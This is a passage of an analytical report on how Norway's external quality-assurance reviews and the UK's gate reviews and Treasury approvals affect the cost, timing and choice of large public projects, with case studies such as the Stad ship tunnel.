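The projects did worse on schedule than on budget. Welde and Engebø found that they finished ten months late on average, and that only about a third kept to both budget and schedule. Since three-quarters kept to budget, about four in ten must have kept to budget but finished late. Delays make people wait longer for a new railway or hospital and force agencies to keep old equipment running, and a project's accounts don't show these effects.

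Welde and Engebø also warn that some large projects still under construction are having trouble with cost and schedule. Overruns on these projects could outweigh savings on many smaller ones without showing in the studies' averages, which give every project the same weight. For example, if ten projects of NOK 1 billion each finish 5 per cent under budget and one project of NOK 20 billion finishes 30 per cent over, the average deviation is an underrun of about 2 per cent, but the state has overspent by NOK 5.5 billion in total.

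Bakke and colleagues list 29 large projects from before the reviews. Two of them, the new national hospital in Oslo and the railway to Gardermoen airport, account for nearly two-thirds of the combined cost overruns on the list.

### The journalists' recount

Bakke and colleagues, who are journalists, began with the 2013 results, which they thought looked too good. Officials in the agencies had told them that the reviews were slow and expensive, and that nobody was sure they worked. They spent more than a year collecting about 270 review reports. The Ministry of Finance told them it neither archived nor evaluated the reports.

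The journalists identified 86 projects that had gone through QA2 between 2000 and 2008, more than twice as many as the researchers had used. They compared each project's final cost, or the latest forecast if it was unfinished, with the P50 and P85 that the outside reviewers had recommended. Of the 86, 67 per cent exceeded the P50 and 38 per cent the P85. The journalists' figures matched the researchers' for the 40 projects in both studies. The overall results differed because of the other 46, of which well over 40 per cent exceeded the P85.

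Some of the missing projects were finished in the ordinary sense. Bergen's light railway was running every ten minutes, and the navy had had its new frigates for years. The researchers said they counted such projects as unfinished because legal disputes could remain. That rule is reasonable for establishing final costs, but troubled projects tend to finish late and end in disputes, so a study of completed projects will include the easier ones first. Professor Knut Samset, who led the research, denied that this had made the results look better than they were, but the journalists' figures suggest that it had.

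Their 38 per cent is not directly comparable with the later studies either, because it includes forecasts and measures costs against the reviewers' recommendations, which Parliament did not have to follow. Once many more projects were finished, about a quarter had exceeded the approved budget, which is nearer to the researchers' figure than to the journalists'.

The journalists also found 29 completed roads, railways and buildings from before the scheme with a first budget above NOK 500 million. Of these, 19, or 66 per cent, had exceeded that budget. The share for the same sectors after 2000 was 65 per cent. The journalists took this as a sign that the reviews had changed little, but acknowledged that the two figures were not directly comparable.

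That comparison is unfair to the reviews. The 65 per cent almost certainly counts projects that exceeded their P50, since only 38 per cent of the whole group exceeded its P85. A P50 contains no reserve, but the budgets of the 1990s did, according to the journalists. It would be fairer to compare the 66 per cent with the quarter of later projects that exceeded their full budgets, and that would show a large improvement. The journalists' list also gives an average overrun of 13 per cent, the same as Odeck and colleagues found for the early roads, though the two groups probably share some roads.

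Both the journalists and the researchers adjusted each budget for rising prices in its own sector. For one of the later projects, the E6 motorway from Svingenskogen to Åsgård, the reviewers' P50 was NOK 1,985 million in 2005, or 2,623 million after adjustment to 2011 with the road price index. The road cost 2,708 million, which counts as an overrun of 3 per cent, although the state paid 36 per cent more than the original figure. The adjustment is reasonable, since no road agency controls the price of asphalt. But if construction prices rise faster than other prices, a road can become more expensive for taxpayers in real terms without any overrun appearing in the statistics.

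Cost figures can't settle some of the journalists' criticisms, such as how long the reviews took. More than a third of the reports took over six months to write, as did 70 per cent of the QA1 reports. A study of new rescue helicopters was ready in 2003, but the Ministry of Finance had it redone to meet the scheme's requirements. In 2014 Norway was still flying its old Sea Kings, and that year's maintenance budget for them was about NOK 500 million, roughly the price of a new helicopter.

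In another case, the reviewers of a new university college building in Bergen were not allowed to assess the forecast of student numbers. The building was already too small when construction began, and the college had to rent more space for NOK 20 million a year. An accurate cost estimate would not have prevented this, because the error was in the student forecast.

### Who pays for the research

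The Ministry of Finance, which runs the reviews, also pays for much of the research on them. Since 2002 it has funded Concept, a research programme at NTNU that follows the projects and keeps a database of them. According to Bakke and colleagues, this funding totalled NOK 85 million up to 2014. Concept financed the road study by Odeck and colleagues, and its list *Articles and Papers* includes the studies by Welde and Klakegg, Welde and Engebø, and Jørgensen and colleagues. The organisation chart in Volden's *Nytt fra Concept-programmet* (2025) includes the ministry, and Klakegg describes improving the review scheme as one of the programme's two main objectives.

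NTNU's Concept programme calls itself independent and "not a part of the QA scheme" on its page *Concept's role*. This is harder to reconcile with another of its pages, *Research group*, which says that the researchers also take part in delivering the projects and in their quality assurance. Bakke and colleagues found that NTNU researchers wrote paid reviews until 2004, two years after they began studying the scheme. Samset reacted strongly to this description, and the journalists sent him their documentation.

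None of this means that the figures are wrong. The journalists had good reason to look for errors, but they found the same costs as the researchers for the 40 projects both groups studied. The researchers have also published results unfavourable to the scheme, such as the ten-month delays and the uninformative cost ranges.

The funding matters more for questions of judgement, such as when a project counts as finished, which estimate to measure it against and how much of an improvement to credit to the reviews. Researchers with no connection to the scheme could usefully check these judgements, but the journalists found hardly anyone in Norway who knew the scheme well without working in it. When they asked the ministry for an interview about the reviews, it suggested they talk to Concept.

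## Which projects Norway chose after the reviews

QA1 is meant to improve the choice of projects. Its effect is much harder to measure than QA2's, because nobody can observe how the rejected alternatives would have turned out. Large projects also take a long time. *Statlige KS-prosjekter som har stoppet opp* (Jordal, Samset and Whist, 2018) reports that by September 2018, only four of the 104 projects that had been through QA1 had reached construction or delivery. Most of the evidence is therefore about what governments decided rather than how the projects turned out.

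### What became of 104 projects

Jordal and colleagues followed all 104 projects through public documents and interviews.

| Status in September 2018 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Went ahead with a chosen solution | 45 |
| Went ahead in an improved form | 6 |
| Still in planning, with no final choice | 17 |
| On hold | 16 |
| Sent back for more study | 12 |
| Rejected in favour of doing nothing | 5 |
| Withdrawn by the promoter | 2 |
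| Approved, then stopped | 1 |

The Cabinet had rejected only about one project in twenty. The researchers expected about 80 per cent to go ahead eventually, many in a better form because of the review. Elsewhere in their report, they class a few projects differently and count six rejections.

A low rejection rate could mean QA1 does little to stop weak projects. It could also mean agencies drop their weakest ideas early because they know outsiders will examine them. A list of reviewed projects can't show whether this happens.

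Some of the projects that stopped are the kind that QA1 ought to catch. For example, the Cabinet rejected a proposal for a state-run emergency towing service; the state could instead hire tugs from private owners as needed. Promoters withdrew bids to hold the Winter Olympics in Tromsø and Oslo just after reviewers showed that the games would cost much more than expected. Oslo had also sounded out voters and politicians, so the review may not have decided the matter. The government also dropped plans for a large new central archive, and instead extended existing archives and added a smaller facility at Tynset.

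The reviewers' support seems to affect which projects the Cabinet approves. Volden, who heads NTNU's Concept programme, studied 58 appraisals and the decisions that followed. According to *Assessing public projects' value for money*, a summary by the British Association for Project Management, the Cabinet almost always approved a project if the agency recommended it as good value and the reviewers agreed, "but not otherwise". This doesn't prove that the reviewers changed anyone's mind, because a project that convinces both an agency and its reviewers is probably more appealing anyway.

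Reviewers may have less influence on which version of a project goes ahead. Egeland's *Evaluering av konseptvalgutredninger* found that, in a sample of transport projects, the government agreed with the agency in about three cases out of four and seldom sided with the reviewers alone. So reviewers may be able to hold up a weak project but not persuade the Cabinet to choose a different one, though the sample is too small to be sure.

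### Why the cheap option disappears

The Cabinet can choose a modest solution only if somebody has worked one out. *Jakten på gode minimumsalternativer* (Volden, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98 per cent of Norwegian concept appraisals recommend a large construction project. *Do nothing, do minimum or do something?* (Volden, Welde and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern and uses the word "always" in its subtitle.

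Of the 112 appraisals examined for the 2025 report, 34 included an apparently cheap option, and only 19 analysed it thoroughly enough to compare it with the larger projects. The researchers had planned to describe appraisals that handled cheap options well, but couldn't find enough of them.

They also interviewed 46 people in Norway and abroad to find out why. Some appraisals start from a mandate that already implies the answer, such as "Future combat aircraft capacity". In others, the alternatives are just different sites for the same building. Agencies also tend to discard measures that another agency would have to carry out, such as new regulations or charges. Volden has compared early appraisals to a sales pitch.

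The first rough screening of options may be the most important step. Agencies usually screen options by how far they would achieve the project's goals, and rarely consider cost. For example, a new road might cost 2,000 million kroner and bring benefits worth 1,800 million, while crash barriers and better warning signs on the old road might cost 100 million and bring benefits worth 250 million. The barriers and signs would fail the screening because they achieve only about a seventh as much as the new road, even though they are the only option whose benefits exceed its cost.

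In the 19 appraisals that properly examined a cheap option, that option generally did badly, both on benefits and overall. Agencies may often be right that small measures don't solve the problem. But they seldom use their transport models on small measures, and outside transport they often judge benefits at their own discretion, which Volden and colleagues think can put small measures at a disadvantage. Nineteen cases can't show which explanation is right.

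This is partly a failure of QA1, whose reviewers are supposed to check whether the agency has considered the full range of solutions. Reviewers do notice the problem. FFI found that in defence projects reviewed from 2019 to 2025, they often criticised agencies for inadequate cost-benefit analyses and for not explaining how they had narrowed the options. Volden's study of 58 appraisals found that the reviews had been essential in reducing optimism about costs and benefits measured in money, but that appraisals might still play down the simplest and cheapest alternatives. Reviewers can correct a wrong figure fairly easily, but they have no figures to work from when the agency never developed an option.

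### Cost growth before Parliament votes

Norway's good record on overruns is measured against the budget that Parliament approves. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol (2015) found that the cost of Norwegian roads rose by an average of 30 to 50 per cent before that point. After approval, the average overrun was negligible. Welde and Odeck (2017), in *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects*, also found substantial increases before the formal decision to build, and suggest that misleading early figures may have led governments to choose the wrong projects.

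Results could be worse for state building projects. *Kostnadsutvikling mellom KS1 og KS2 i byggeprosjekter* (Ulstein, Wifstad and colleagues, 2015) covers four projects for Statsbygg, the state's building agency. These were all the Statsbygg projects that had been through both reviews when the study began, so they were not selected for poor results.

| Project | Growth in expected cost from QA1 to QA2 | Main reasons |
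|---|---|---|
| Campus Ås, for the veterinary college | 138% (over NOK 3 billion) | More laboratories and advanced equipment, and 34 buildings to demolish |
| National Museum | 54% (NOK 1.9 billion) | A landmark building instead of a plain one |
| National Archives | 46% (over NOK 250 million) | 30% more floor space |
| Public Health Institute | 30% (over NOK 800 million) | More laboratories, higher environmental standards and temporary premises |

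Some of this growth came from decisions nobody could have foreseen at QA1. For example, the government later moved the forensic medicine institute into the Public Health Institute's building. But all four QA1 estimates were also too low given what people knew at the time. The National Museum's estimate assumed a plain building, even though it was already clear that the museum would be a landmark. An international design competition with no cost ceiling then raised the cost further. None of the four projects had a cost target during planning.

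Ulstein and colleagues work for firms that carry out these reviews for the Ministry of Finance, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses. People at Statsbygg pointed out that some of the reviews were among the first of their kind and everyone had learned a lot since.

Ulstein and colleagues suspect that the estimates for at least three of the buildings were meant only for comparing solutions, not for predicting the cost. But low estimates at QA1 can do harm even if they are equally low for every building option, because one alternative is always to do nothing, and its cost doesn't grow in the same way. Suppose that museum A has benefits of 150 and an estimated cost of 100, and museum B has benefits of 120 and an estimated cost of 90. Museum A looks best, with a net benefit of 50. If both costs then rise by 54 per cent, A is still better than B, but its net benefit is −4,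 so the government would have done better to build neither.

The management targets and change logs that the Ministry of Finance introduced in 2017 seem to have helped control costs. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* (Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, 2025) examined 20 road, railway, building and digital projects and found that estimates at the end of the preliminary project were on average only 3 per cent above the target. Estimates rose mainly because plans became more detailed, and savings came mainly from deliberate changes, including cuts. New requirements from outside the project, which an agency could easily blame for increases, accounted for very little.

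The 3 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. Ulstein and colleagues measured growth from QA1, while the 2025 study measured it from targets that agencies set later, after turning the Cabinet's choice into a specific project. Any growth before then became part of the target. The 2025 study's researchers recommend studying the gap between QA1 and the target. They also had no similar projects without targets for comparison, and the change logs often failed to record who had made a decision or what it would cost.

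They did not examine benefits either. An agency can meet its target by designing a better building for less money or by leaving out laboratories that its scientists need, and the cost figures would look the same. Some interviewees worried that the focus on investment costs left too little attention for users and later running costs.

### How politicians use the reports

For *Topp-politikeres bruk av beslutningsgrunnlaget for store statlige investeringer* (2023), Ydersbond, Tveit and colleagues interviewed 20 current and former top politicians from across the political spectrum. Most read the summary or conclusions of a review, and a few read the whole report. Ministers and their deputies could rely on civil servants to explain the details, but members of Parliament had far less help. Politicians read more carefully when a project was controversial, such as when it was getting bad press.

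Politicians were frank about using the reports selectively. Supporters of a project quote a favourable review, while opponents quote the costs. A politician who dislikes the result of a cost-benefit analysis often looks for weak assumptions in it. The decision usually depends on whether top politicians, especially in the government, think the project should go ahead, not on whether its calculated benefits exceed its costs.

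The politicians disagreed about when the real decision takes place, partly because a project can stop at almost any stage until it has funding. But several said that it often comes early, after the agency's appraisal and before QA1. In those cases, ministers have already made up their minds before the review begins, and the reviewers can realistically change only the project's size or timing.

Even so, nearly all the politicians found the scheme useful. They thought it stopped some very poor projects, scaled down or postponed others, and made agencies more careful. This praise deserves some caution, since politicians have an interest in appearing to follow a careful process, and the Concept programme commissioned the study. Their admissions that colleagues use evidence opportunistically or give in to lobbying are more persuasive, because they do politicians no credit. The researchers suggest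 that Parliament could consider projects after QA1, when it could still influence the choice of solution.

### Value for money on the roads

Norwegian roads became worse value after the reviews began, whereas one might expect them to have improved if the reviews had made politicians unwilling to fund poor projects. In *Fra gevinst til tap* (2025), Welde and Tveter collected 360 cost-benefit analyses of roads from 1973 to 2024, mostly from documents presented to Parliament. They compared the roads by net benefit per krone invested. For example, a road that costs 1,000 million kroner and brings benefits worth 700 million scores −0.3. The average was clearly positive in the 1980s and 1990s, but it has been negative and falling since about 2000.

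The true decline in the average was probably steeper than these figures show. Over time, analysts began to use lower discount rates, which give future benefits more weight, and to count benefits over longer periods. Both changes make a road look better.

The downward trend disappears once Welde and Tveter account for two other factors, so the reviews didn't cause it. Construction costs rose much faster than prices in general, and new roads saved less travel time, presumably because Norway had already built the most useful ones. The data also include many roads that never went through QA1. But a country that is running out of good roads to build has more need of a system that can reject projects, and Norway kept approving roads that its own analysts expected to be worth less than they cost. Welde and Tveter cite several earlier studies that found no clear link between a road's calculated value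 and its priority.

Sweden is a useful comparison because its roads and methods of analysis are similar to Norway's, but its finance ministry does not run an outside review scheme. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* compares the two countries using documents and ten interviews. Both countries introduced more formal checks, which raised early cost estimates, but neither prevented projects with low benefits. Cost-benefit results appear to carry more weight in Sweden, even though Norway has the stricter process.

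This suggests that compulsory outside review isn't enough to make governments choose good value, and isn't the only way to encourage it. However, ten interviews can't explain the difference. Swedish politicians also bypass the analysis. According to a study cited in the comparison, Sweden's government set up a commission to promote high-speed rail even though it knew the line couldn't pass its transport agency's cost-benefit test.

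### Evaluations of finished projects

The Concept programme also evaluates projects after they have opened. For example, Welde, Bull-Berg and Olsson (2017) evaluated two railway projects that had been in use for about six years, the Gevingåsen tunnel and the line from Barkåker to Tønsberg.

By November 2025, the programme had evaluated 45 projects. It judges each on six criteria: efficient delivery, achievement of its goals, side effects, relevance to real needs, whether the benefits will last, and value for money.

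According to Volden's summary, the projects did well on delivery and controlled costs well once construction had started, though costs had often grown before that. Users generally benefited, but it was sometimes hard to show that the project was the cause, and agencies did little to check whether they had met their goals. Most projects were relevant and fitted government policy. Value for money was weaker, because the goals "could have been reached in cheaper ways". She also thinks agencies should pay more attention to side effects, both good and bad.

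The finding about cheaper alternatives fits well with the lack of cheap options in the appraisals. But these evaluations are a poor test of QA1, because they cover only projects that governments built, and many of those are too old to have gone through QA1. When the programme published a synthesis of 20 evaluations in 2018, no project that had been through QA1 had been in use long enough to evaluate.

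Newer projects should provide better evidence. The programme's evaluations for 2025 included Campus Ås and the archives at Tynset, two of the four buildings whose costs had risen sharply between QA1 and QA2. If they are worth their final cost, Norway was right to choose them even though the early estimates were wrong.

### The Stad ship tunnel

The Norwegian Coastal Administration plans to cut a ship tunnel through the Stad peninsula in western Norway so that ships can avoid the sea around it. The agency's *The Stad Ship tunnel project* calls these waters the most exposed on the country's coast. The tunnel will be 1,700 metres long, 50 metres high and 36 metres wide, large enough for coastal passenger ships.

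Governments have changed their minds about the tunnel since the 1990s. Gro Harlem Brundtland's government dropped it in 1996 because of its limited benefits, and Kjell Magne Bondevik's government revived it two years later. Reviewers examined the cost in 2003. After Norway introduced QA1 in 2005, the Coastal Administration had to return to an earlier stage and compare alternatives. Reviewers examined the resulting appraisal in 2012.

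Analysts made 12 cost-benefit analyses of the planned tunnel over about three decades, according to Jordal and colleagues. Several were negative, and the results got worse as the planned tunnel got larger. The need for it also shrank, because boats had become larger and safer and crews could check wave forecasts online. In 2018, the QA2 reviewers concluded that the tunnel would cost far more and benefit society far less than earlier studies had assumed.

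Parliament approved the Stad ship tunnel anyway in 2021, with a budget of NOK 4.1 billion, later adjusted for prices to 5.3 billion. The Coastal Administration invited bids in December 2024, and Bosworth's *Norway halts Stad ship tunnel project as costs nearly double* reports that all three offers were far above the budget. The agency's estimate had reached NOK 9.6 billion, and in its 2026 budget the government proposed halting the project. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told NRK in October 2025 that the tunnel was simply too expensive, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Budget Includes Money to Construct World's First Ship Tunnel*.

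In March 2026, the Norwegian Coastal Administration (2026) submitted a lower revised estimate for the Stad ship tunnel, which it attributed to competition between the three bidders and cheaper designs for the entrances and fenders. In June, the centre-left parties agreed to fund the start of construction (Norwegian Coastal Administration, *We Are Ready to Build the Stad Ship Tunnel*). On 19 June, Parliament approved a new P85 budget of NOK 8.588 billion, according to the agency. A week later, the agency awarded the contract to the Norwegian builder AF Gruppen (AF Gruppen, *Building the world's first ship tunnel*, 2026). Major construction is due to begin in 2027, and the work should take about five years.

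The new budget is 62 per cent above the old one, even after the price adjustment:

8.588 / 5.3 ≈ 1.62

If the tunnel ends up costing NOK 8.5 billion, it will be 1 per cent under the 2026 budget but 60 per cent over the 2021 one.

The reviewers had warned politicians of higher costs and lower benefits three years before Parliament first approved the tunnel. Because the bids exceeded the budget ceiling, the agency had to return to Parliament before the main work began, and it simplified the design in the meantime. Parliament still chose to build after seeing real prices.

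### A seal of approval or a democratic choice

The Stad tunnel illustrates a serious criticism of the reviews, that they can lend authority to decisions politicians have already made. A government that wants a project can point to a long appraisal and an independent report as proof that it acted carefully, whatever the report concluded. Ninety-eight per cent of appraisals recommended large projects, which supports this criticism, as do politicians' own accounts of when decisions really take place.

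The usual reply is that elected politicians are entitled to value things that a cost-benefit analysis leaves out, and the scheme leaves the decision to them. A Norwegian government report on such analyses, *Appointment, terms of reference and recommendations*, likewise treats them as information rather than a decision rule.

There are good reasons for this. Nyborg's *Project evaluation with democratic decision-making* points out that a cost-benefit analysis measures only people's total net willingness to pay. Someone who would pay 10,000 kroner for a faster road therefore counts ten times as much as someone who would pay 1,000, even if the only difference is that the second person is poorer. Nyborg and Spangen's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Democratic Ideal* finds that ranking projects this way conflicts with basic criteria for democratic decisions. The results also depend on uncertain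 assumptions. Volden notes that a project's expected lifetime has a large effect on its calculated value, but that analysts seldom base the lifetime they assume on evidence.

A negative cost-benefit result does not by itself show that Parliament was wrong about Stad. Its members may have valued safer sailing and closer ties between coastal towns more than the analysts did. But this defends only the politicians' final choice and doesn't excuse an appraisal that leaves out the cheap alternatives. A politician who cares a great deal about safety at sea still needs to know whether better forecasts or stricter rules for sailing in bad weather would achieve most of the safety gain for a fraction of the price.

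Voters also have difficulty judging whether politicians had good reasons for going against the reviewers. The memos in which ministers recommend a solution to the Cabinet are confidential, and even Jordal and colleagues couldn't read them. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether a minister overruled the reviewers to keep a remote community alive or to please a lobby.

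## Gate reviews of major projects in the United Kingdom

British reviewers examine a project more often than Norwegian reviewers do, but for only a few days at a time. The Office of Government Commerce, which then oversaw government purchasing and projects, introduced these gate reviews in 2001, according to *Assurance for high risk projects* (2010) by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending on behalf of Parliament. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), part of the Treasury, now runs the reviews.

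### The sequence of gates

Each gate comes before an important decision or stage. Suppose the Ministry of Justice wants to spend £2 billion on new prisons.

| Gate | Main question for the prisons |
|---|---|
| 1. Business justification | Does the country need more prison places, and are new prisons a good way to provide them? |
| 2. Delivery strategy | Is there a sound plan for designing, buying and building them? |
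| 3. Investment decision | Should the ministry sign the main contracts? |
| 4. Readiness for service | Are the buildings, staff and computer systems ready for prisoners? |
| 5. Operations and benefits | Do the prisons deliver what the ministry promised? |

Gate 1 covers some of the same ground as Norway's QA1. According to NISTA's *Gate 1 review*, a guide for reviewers, the reviewers check whether the project team has considered a wide enough range of options, worked out the whole-life cost of each and justified its shortlist. For the prisons, the options might include extending existing ones. Gate 3 comes at roughly the same point as QA2, just before the government commits most of the money. Gates 4 and 5 come after the front-end stage and can catch problems that arise long after Norway's two reviews have finished.

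### What a review team does

According to NISTA's *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews*, the preparation takes much longer than the review itself. The project team first fills in a form rating the project's risk. A NISTA official meets the project manager 12 to 14 weeks before the review to agree the review's scope and the skills the reviewers will need. About two weeks before the review, the reviewers spend around three hours with the project team and the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project's success. The owner describes progress and any worries, and the reviewers and the project team agree whom to interview and which documents to read.

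The review consists mainly of interviews. For the prisons, the team might talk to the ministry's finance director, prison governors and the builders. At the end of each day, the reviewers usually tell the owner what they have found, and the owner can clear up misunderstandings or offer more evidence. On the last day, the reviewers hand over a draft report. It usually contains six to eight recommendations, each marked critical, essential or recommended. It also lists serious obstacles outside the project's control, such as an unclear government policy. The owner may correct factual errors but cannot negotiate the rating.

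The owner gets advice quickly, while it is still useful. But the reviewers depend heavily on the people they are reviewing. The project team books the interviews and supplies the documents, and the guidance describes the owner as the "primary client". A team that wanted to hide a problem would have some chance of succeeding. As one safeguard, NISTA always gets a copy of the report, and a red rating goes to the Treasury and to the department's accounting officer, the senior civil servant who answers to Parliament for its spending.

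Reviewers also have little chance of making their own cost estimate in a few days. They can ask what the £2 billion for the prisons includes and how it compares with the cost of the last prison built, but they cannot rebuild the estimate from its parts the way Norway's reviewers do in a QA2, which takes two to five months.

### What the ratings mean

Reviewers sum up their judgement in a delivery confidence rating, which now has three colours.

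| Rating | Success on time, cost and quality | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Highly likely, with no major issues that threaten it | Ready for the next stage |
| Amber | Feasible, but significant issues need attention | Can proceed, with conditions and deadlines for meeting them |
| Red | Appears unachievable, with major issues that do not seem manageable at this stage | Should not proceed until the issues are under control and someone has confirmed that the project is still viable |

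The rating covers whether a project will meet its aims, not whether those aims are worth the money. An unneeded airport could be rated green if construction were on schedule. Reviewers do consider value for money at Gate 1, but it is not part of the colour definitions.

The colour ratings are also vaguer than Norway's percentiles, which researchers can check against final costs. A green rating means that successful delivery appears "highly likely", which could mean a 75 or 95 per cent chance.

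A project can also improve its rating by relaxing its targets. Suppose the prisons are rated red because the ministry cannot build them for £2 billion by 2030. If the budget rises to £2.6 billion and the deadline moves to 2033, the same prisons could be rated green. Both ratings would be correct, but the prisons would cost the taxpayer 30 per cent more and open three years later than first planned.

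### The Treasury's review group

In 2007–08 the Treasury began using a second kind of review, by the Major Projects Review Group, for the largest projects. The group typically dealt with projects above £1 billion, and with others that were unusually innovative or complex. A gate review advised the project's owner, whereas the group advised Treasury ministers on whether the project was achievable, affordable and good value. It could recommend that a project go ahead, with or without conditions, or stop.

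The group's reviews were therefore closer to Norway's, whose findings go to the finance ministry as well as to the ministry that wants the project. Ministers still made the decision. By March 2009 the group had carried out 27 reviews, at an estimated £82,000 each. The National Audit Office judged the group effective at informing investment decisions, partly because it reviewed projects early, and people in government valued its commercial experts.

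### The 2010 audit

By March 2009 the Office of Government Commerce had carried out 1,228 gate reviews of high-risk projects, at about £40,000 each. (The figure of more than 1,700 by 2006 mentioned earlier probably includes lower-risk projects, which departments reviewed themselves.) The National Audit Office estimated that all central assurance of high-risk projects cost £8.3 million in 2008–09, including £5.7 million for gate reviews and £1.6 million for the Major Projects Review Group. The reviews were very cheap compared with the projects, since the 42 largest or riskiest alone were spending £10.5 billion a year.

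The reviews were also compulsory, but some projects skipped gates. The Treasury had given the Office of Government Commerce a clear mandate to review high-risk projects, but the Office did not enforce it because departments were responsible for their own projects and money. In practice, departments could choose whether to follow the guidance. Project owners also told the auditors that the risk form could be manipulated to influence how much scrutiny a project got. The Office was not confident that it knew of every project that might need a review.

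A red rating did not itself stop a project. The department decided whether to continue, and the auditors found no example of a red-rated project that had stopped because of a gate review. The reviews could still be useful, since their purpose was to help projects succeed, and a red rating may have led some owners to fix serious problems.

Of the people the auditors consulted, 96 per cent said that central assurance added something to what departments did themselves, and 85 per cent of those interviewed found the recommendations of gate reviews and the Major Projects Review Group specific enough to act on. But 68 per cent felt that assurance had not picked up problems in time. The last figure is stronger evidence than the other two, because people who take part in a review system have reasons to speak well of it. Some gate reviews in the auditors' own sample had also missed well-known causes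 of project failure. The auditors noted that gate reviews lasted at most five days and tended to rely on opinion.

The National Audit Office found strong evidence that assurance had helped individual projects, but concluded that the benefits were difficult to quantify. No standard method existed for measuring the reviews' effect on time, cost or quality.

### The £500 million illustration

The same audit contains a figure that is easy to misread, a possible saving of about £500 million. The auditors took the projected cost overrun on major defence projects, which must have been about £5 billion, and worked out what the government would save if assurance helped to reduce it by 10 per cent:

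£5 billion × 10% = £500 million

The auditors assumed the 10 per cent figure only to illustrate what a reduction would be worth. They did not observe any reduction.

The calculation does show how little the reviews would have to achieve to pay for themselves:

£8.3 million / £5 billion ≈ 0.17%

If the reviews reduced the defence overrun by even 0.2 per cent, the savings would cover the cost of assuring every high-risk project in central government. This is a good reason to try them, but the same calculation would support trying any cheap scheme, including one that had no effect. A smaller overrun may also mean only that the budget was higher.

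### Linking reviews to Treasury approval

The government accepted much of this criticism. In January 2011 the prime minister issued a mandate for a new body, the Major Projects Authority, which started work in March as a partnership between the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. The National Audit Office's *Assurance for major projects* (2012) examined its first year.

The most important change linked Treasury funding to reviews. A major project normally needs Treasury approval for each of three business cases. The strategic outline case sets out the problem and a shortlist of options, the outline business case identifies the preferred option, and the full business case contains the final terms after suppliers have bid. The Treasury had previously decided case by case whether to ask for a review. Under the new rules, a review had to come before each approval. Each project also had to draw up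 a plan of all its reviews and approvals, and the Treasury would normally release money only if the project kept to its plan.

Projects had to undergo a review, but a poor result did not automatically stop them. The Authority could not stop projects or withdraw their funding itself, but it could advise the Treasury, which had both powers. Project owners had to carry out the reviewers' recommendations or formally state why they had not.

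The 2012 audit found that reviews had become more demanding. A new type, the project assessment review, could take place at any stage and go into more detail. In one, reviewers examined how the welfare department was using particular data to design Universal Credit, a benefit that replaced several others. Treasury officials told the auditors that better recommendations helped them make a stronger case to ministers against failing projects.

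Two cases suggest that reviews could now help stop a project. The Authority reviewed the health service's national computer programme in May 2011, and its findings were a key factor in the decision to dismantle the programme. The energy department withdrew from its first competition to build a demonstration plant for capturing and storing carbon dioxide after reviewers strongly doubted that it could reach an acceptable outcome.

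These are the best examples of British reviews affecting which projects went ahead, but they don't show what the reviews achieved by themselves. The National Audit Office and a parliamentary committee had also criticised the health programme, and all three sets of findings were named as reasons for the decision. The programme was well under way by then, so the review did not prevent the original mistake.

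The new system was understaffed. The Authority started with 28 staff, down from 45 in the team it replaced, but had to report on 205 projects, up from about 40 under the old system. It sometimes struggled to find reviewers at short notice. Reviewers often accepted the figures in a project's business case without looking closely at the analysis behind them, so a weak case could escape challenge. The senior Treasury officials responsible for public spending attended only two of the Authority's six board meetings between April and December 2011, even though the new system depended on the Treasury using the Authority's findings.

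Even with more staff, a review that lasts a few days can miss what happens afterwards. The oil company Shell dealt with this by assigning full-time experts to its riskiest projects. They were independent of the project team, reported directly to the board and could order a further review at once if they saw trouble. The National Audit Office recommended something similar in 2010, but the Authority said it lacked the resources.

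The annual cost of assurance had fallen to an estimated £6.3 million, mainly because the Authority spent less on management and consultants. Nobody could tell whether the government was getting better value for this money, because by 2012 it had still not measured how reviews affected projects, despite a National Audit Office recommendation in 2010 to do so.

### The rules in 2026

The Infrastructure and Projects Authority later took over this work. On 1 April 2025 it merged with the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised on long-term needs, to form NISTA.

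A year later the government cut the number of projects under central oversight from more than 200 to 81, according to NISTA's *Government Major Projects Portfolio data April 2026* (2026). To qualify, a project must now support a top government priority, have a whole-life cost above £1 billion and stand to benefit most from central support and scrutiny. Departments manage assurance for the other projects, though the Treasury still scrutinises spending on those that need its approval.

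NISTA's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities* presents the cut as a way to concentrate expert help where it adds most. This makes sense, given how thinly the Major Projects Authority had to spread its staff. But a department that wants to build a £900 million project will now organise the project's reviews itself, unless the government makes an exception. As with Norway's state railway company, such a review is less independent than one the finance ministry helps to commission.

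HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes*, in force since 1 April 2026, sets out what happens to the projects that remain. The Ministry of Justice would need a feasibility study of its prison programme before starting detailed planning. NISTA would then arrange reviews before the main Treasury approvals. The Treasury's own staff examine most projects on paper. Riskier ones go before a panel of officials, and the riskiest or most expensive go before the review group, now called the Major Project Review Group.

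Projects above £10 billion can count as "mega projects" and go to a separate panel that advises the prime minister, the chancellor and the responsible minister. The first three were the Sizewell C nuclear power station, the Dreadnought submarines and the High Speed 2 railway.

A red rating has more force than it did in 2010. The review group will consider a project only if it has a green or amber rating from a recent review, which takes 5 to 15 days. If the prisons were red, they would first have to go through a recovery process:

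1. The ministry draws up an action plan, and reviewers return, normally within 8 to 10 weeks, to check whether it is working.
2. If the rating is still red, senior Treasury officials meet the project's owner and the accounting officer to find out why.
3. They agree a recovery plan, with a date for returning to the normal process and temporary funding until then.

A red rating can now delay a major approval, but the project can keep spending in the meantime. This is reasonable if the alternative is to dismiss a skilled team and rehire it six months later. However, continued spending can also make a troubled project steadily more expensive to abandon.

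The review group can now formally recommend approval, approval with conditions or a "reset", which is a substantial change to a project's aims, timetable or cost. It no longer has the formal option to recommend stopping a project, so none of its three options would quite fit if its members thought the country did not need the prisons at all. The Treasury can still withhold money from a project, or cancel it, if the project does not meet the recommendations from its reviews.

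### The latest ratings

NISTA's annual report on major projects (2026) gives the most recent ratings, which date from the end of March 2026, just before the government reduced the portfolio. The Association for Project Management's article *From transparency to transformation* gives the figures for the year before.

| Rating | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 14% | 15% (29 projects) |
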